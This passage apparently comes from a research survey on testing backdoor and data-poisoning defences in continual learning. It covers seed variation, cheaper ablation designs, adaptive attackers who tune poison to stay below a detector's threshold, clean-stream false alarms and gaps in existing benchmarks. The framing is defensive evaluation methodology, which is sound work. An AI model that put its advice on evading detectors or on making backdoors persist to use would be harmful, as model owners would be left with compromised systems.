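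**Random seeds.** The main results of Lin and colleagues show the danger of relying on one run. A defence that fine-tunes the model scored 39.2% on clean CIFAR-100 and 74.4% on CIFAR-100 poisoned with BadNets. The replay method DER++ scored 39.8% without poison and 61.8% under the latent task backdoor. Poisoning is unlikely to have caused these gains of 35 and 22 points.

In a separate test with three seeds, DER++ averaged 42.9% under BadNets, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with 33.0% in the main results. Variation between seeds is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the settings may also have differed. Repeated runs of both the clean and poisoned versions would have exposed this discrepancy. Five runs are a reasonable minimum, although detecting small differences between methods may take more.

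A fair test of whether pretraining helps a model resist poisoning would run a pretrained network and one trained from scratch on the same data stream. Hu and Duan found that accuracy held up better under attack with a frozen pretrained network than with a network trained from scratch, and they attribute this to the features the pretrained network had already learned. That is plausible, but they tested the pretrained network on CIFAR-100 and the other on CIFAR-10, so the difference in datasets could also explain the result.

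Testing every combination of settings would take a lot of computation. Suppose a researcher tests a method that has both a penalty and a memory, with five positions for the poison, three penalty strengths, three buffer sizes, five task orders and two networks. With five seeds each, that makes $5 \times 3 \times 3 \times 5 \times 2 \times 5 = 2{,}250$ poisoned runs. Changing one thing at a time from a standard setting takes only 14 settings, or 70 poisoned runs. It also takes 50 clean runs rather than 70, because moving the poison doesn't require a new clean run. This approach would miss harmful combinations, such as a small buffer together with an early attack, so the researcher should add a few that seem likely to be harmful.

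### Test the defence against attackers and honest suppliers

A defence may look much stronger against an attacker who hasn't prepared for it. Li and colleagues tested a defence called RIGBD on a citation dataset in the class-incremental scenario, where it lowered BadGCL's success rate from 98.7% to 94.2%. When they removed the part of BadGCL that controls the trigger's structure, RIGBD lowered the rate from 98.5% to 69.8%. Both versions of the attack worked almost equally well without a defence, so a researcher who had tried only the second would have greatly overestimated RIGBD.

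The attacker in a test should know how the defence works and have a chance to redesign the poison. If the defence is a detector with a threshold, the attacker should look for the most harmful poison that stays below it. Sharshar and colleagues do this for replay audits by maximizing harm within the audit's limit. Repeating the search at several thresholds would show how much damage an owner must accept to get fewer false alarms.

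The test should also measure how much each defence lowers accuracy. Of the five defences that Li and colleagues tried, A²GBD reduced BadGCL's success the most, from 98.7% to 89.4%, but it also lowered average accuracy from 77.9% to 68.9%. An owner who used it would lose 9 points of accuracy and still have a backdoor that worked about nine times in ten. The test should run each defence on a completely clean stream as well, since most owners will bear the loss of accuracy even if nobody attacks them.

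That clean stream should include unusual tasks, since a detector may wrongly flag them as attacks. Examples include drawings after a series of photographs, pictures from a supplier with poor cameras, a task with very similar classes, and an old task that returns after a long absence.

Testers could create some of these tasks by applying ordinary corruptions, such as blur, to images. Pawlak and colleagues describe the mildest of their five corruption levels as negligible and comparable to data augmentation, the small random changes that researchers routinely make to training images. A detector that rejects a task with blur this mild would probably reject data from many honest suppliers.

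The number of honest tasks matters as well, because a few successes say little about a rare error. If a detector raises no false alarms in $m$ independent clean tasks, the researcher can be 95% confident that the true rate is below $q$ only when

$$(1-q)^m \le 0.05$$

For $q = 1\%$, this requires 299 clean tasks. The researcher should also report the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of unusual task, because a detector that always rejects drawings could still have a low overall rate.

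### What existing benchmarks cover

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 contain parts of this protocol, but none of them contains all of it.

| Project | What it covers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Three image datasets, three backdoors and eleven competing methods | One run for the main results, one measurement at the end, and only a frozen pretrained network |
| BadGCL, Li and colleagues | Four graph datasets, four learning methods, success after each task, changes of order and five defences | No attacker limited to supplying data, and no false-alarm rates |
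| Pawlak and colleagues | Harm to past and future tasks, position of the poison, penalty strength and false alarms | No backdoors, no streams with several poisoned tasks, and no attacker who knows the detector |
| Sharshar and colleagues | Harm and visibility under several audits of replay | No poisoned data |

The study by Lin and colleagues is the closest to a common test for image classifiers, because it runs many methods against the same attacks with the same pretrained network. But the attacker poisons every task, so the results don't show how long a backdoor lasts after the poisoning stops. BadGCL's evaluation covers persistence much better and averages five runs, but it applies only to graph networks and assumes the attacker controls training in the first task. Combining the two designs would fill many of the gaps in testing for backdoors, but it still wouldn't test forced forgetting.

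Other robustness benchmarks cover attacks at test time. *SAE*, a toolkit that the AAAI conference accepted in 2026, trains class-incremental models and compares several ways of fooling them with altered inputs. It builds on PyCIL, a collection of class-incremental methods, which makes it easier to run the same attack on many learners. A high score on these benchmarks is little evidence that a method resists poisoning, because the attacker doesn't change the training data.

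*Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (2025) is also about test-time attacks, but its design would suit poisoning experiments. The attacker prepares deceptive inputs using an early version of the model and tries them on the final version. A poisoning benchmark could give the attacker an outdated copy of the model and measure how quickly the poison becomes less effective as the copy falls further behind the current version. This would show whether an owner who once published a model's weights is still at risk after keeping later versions private.
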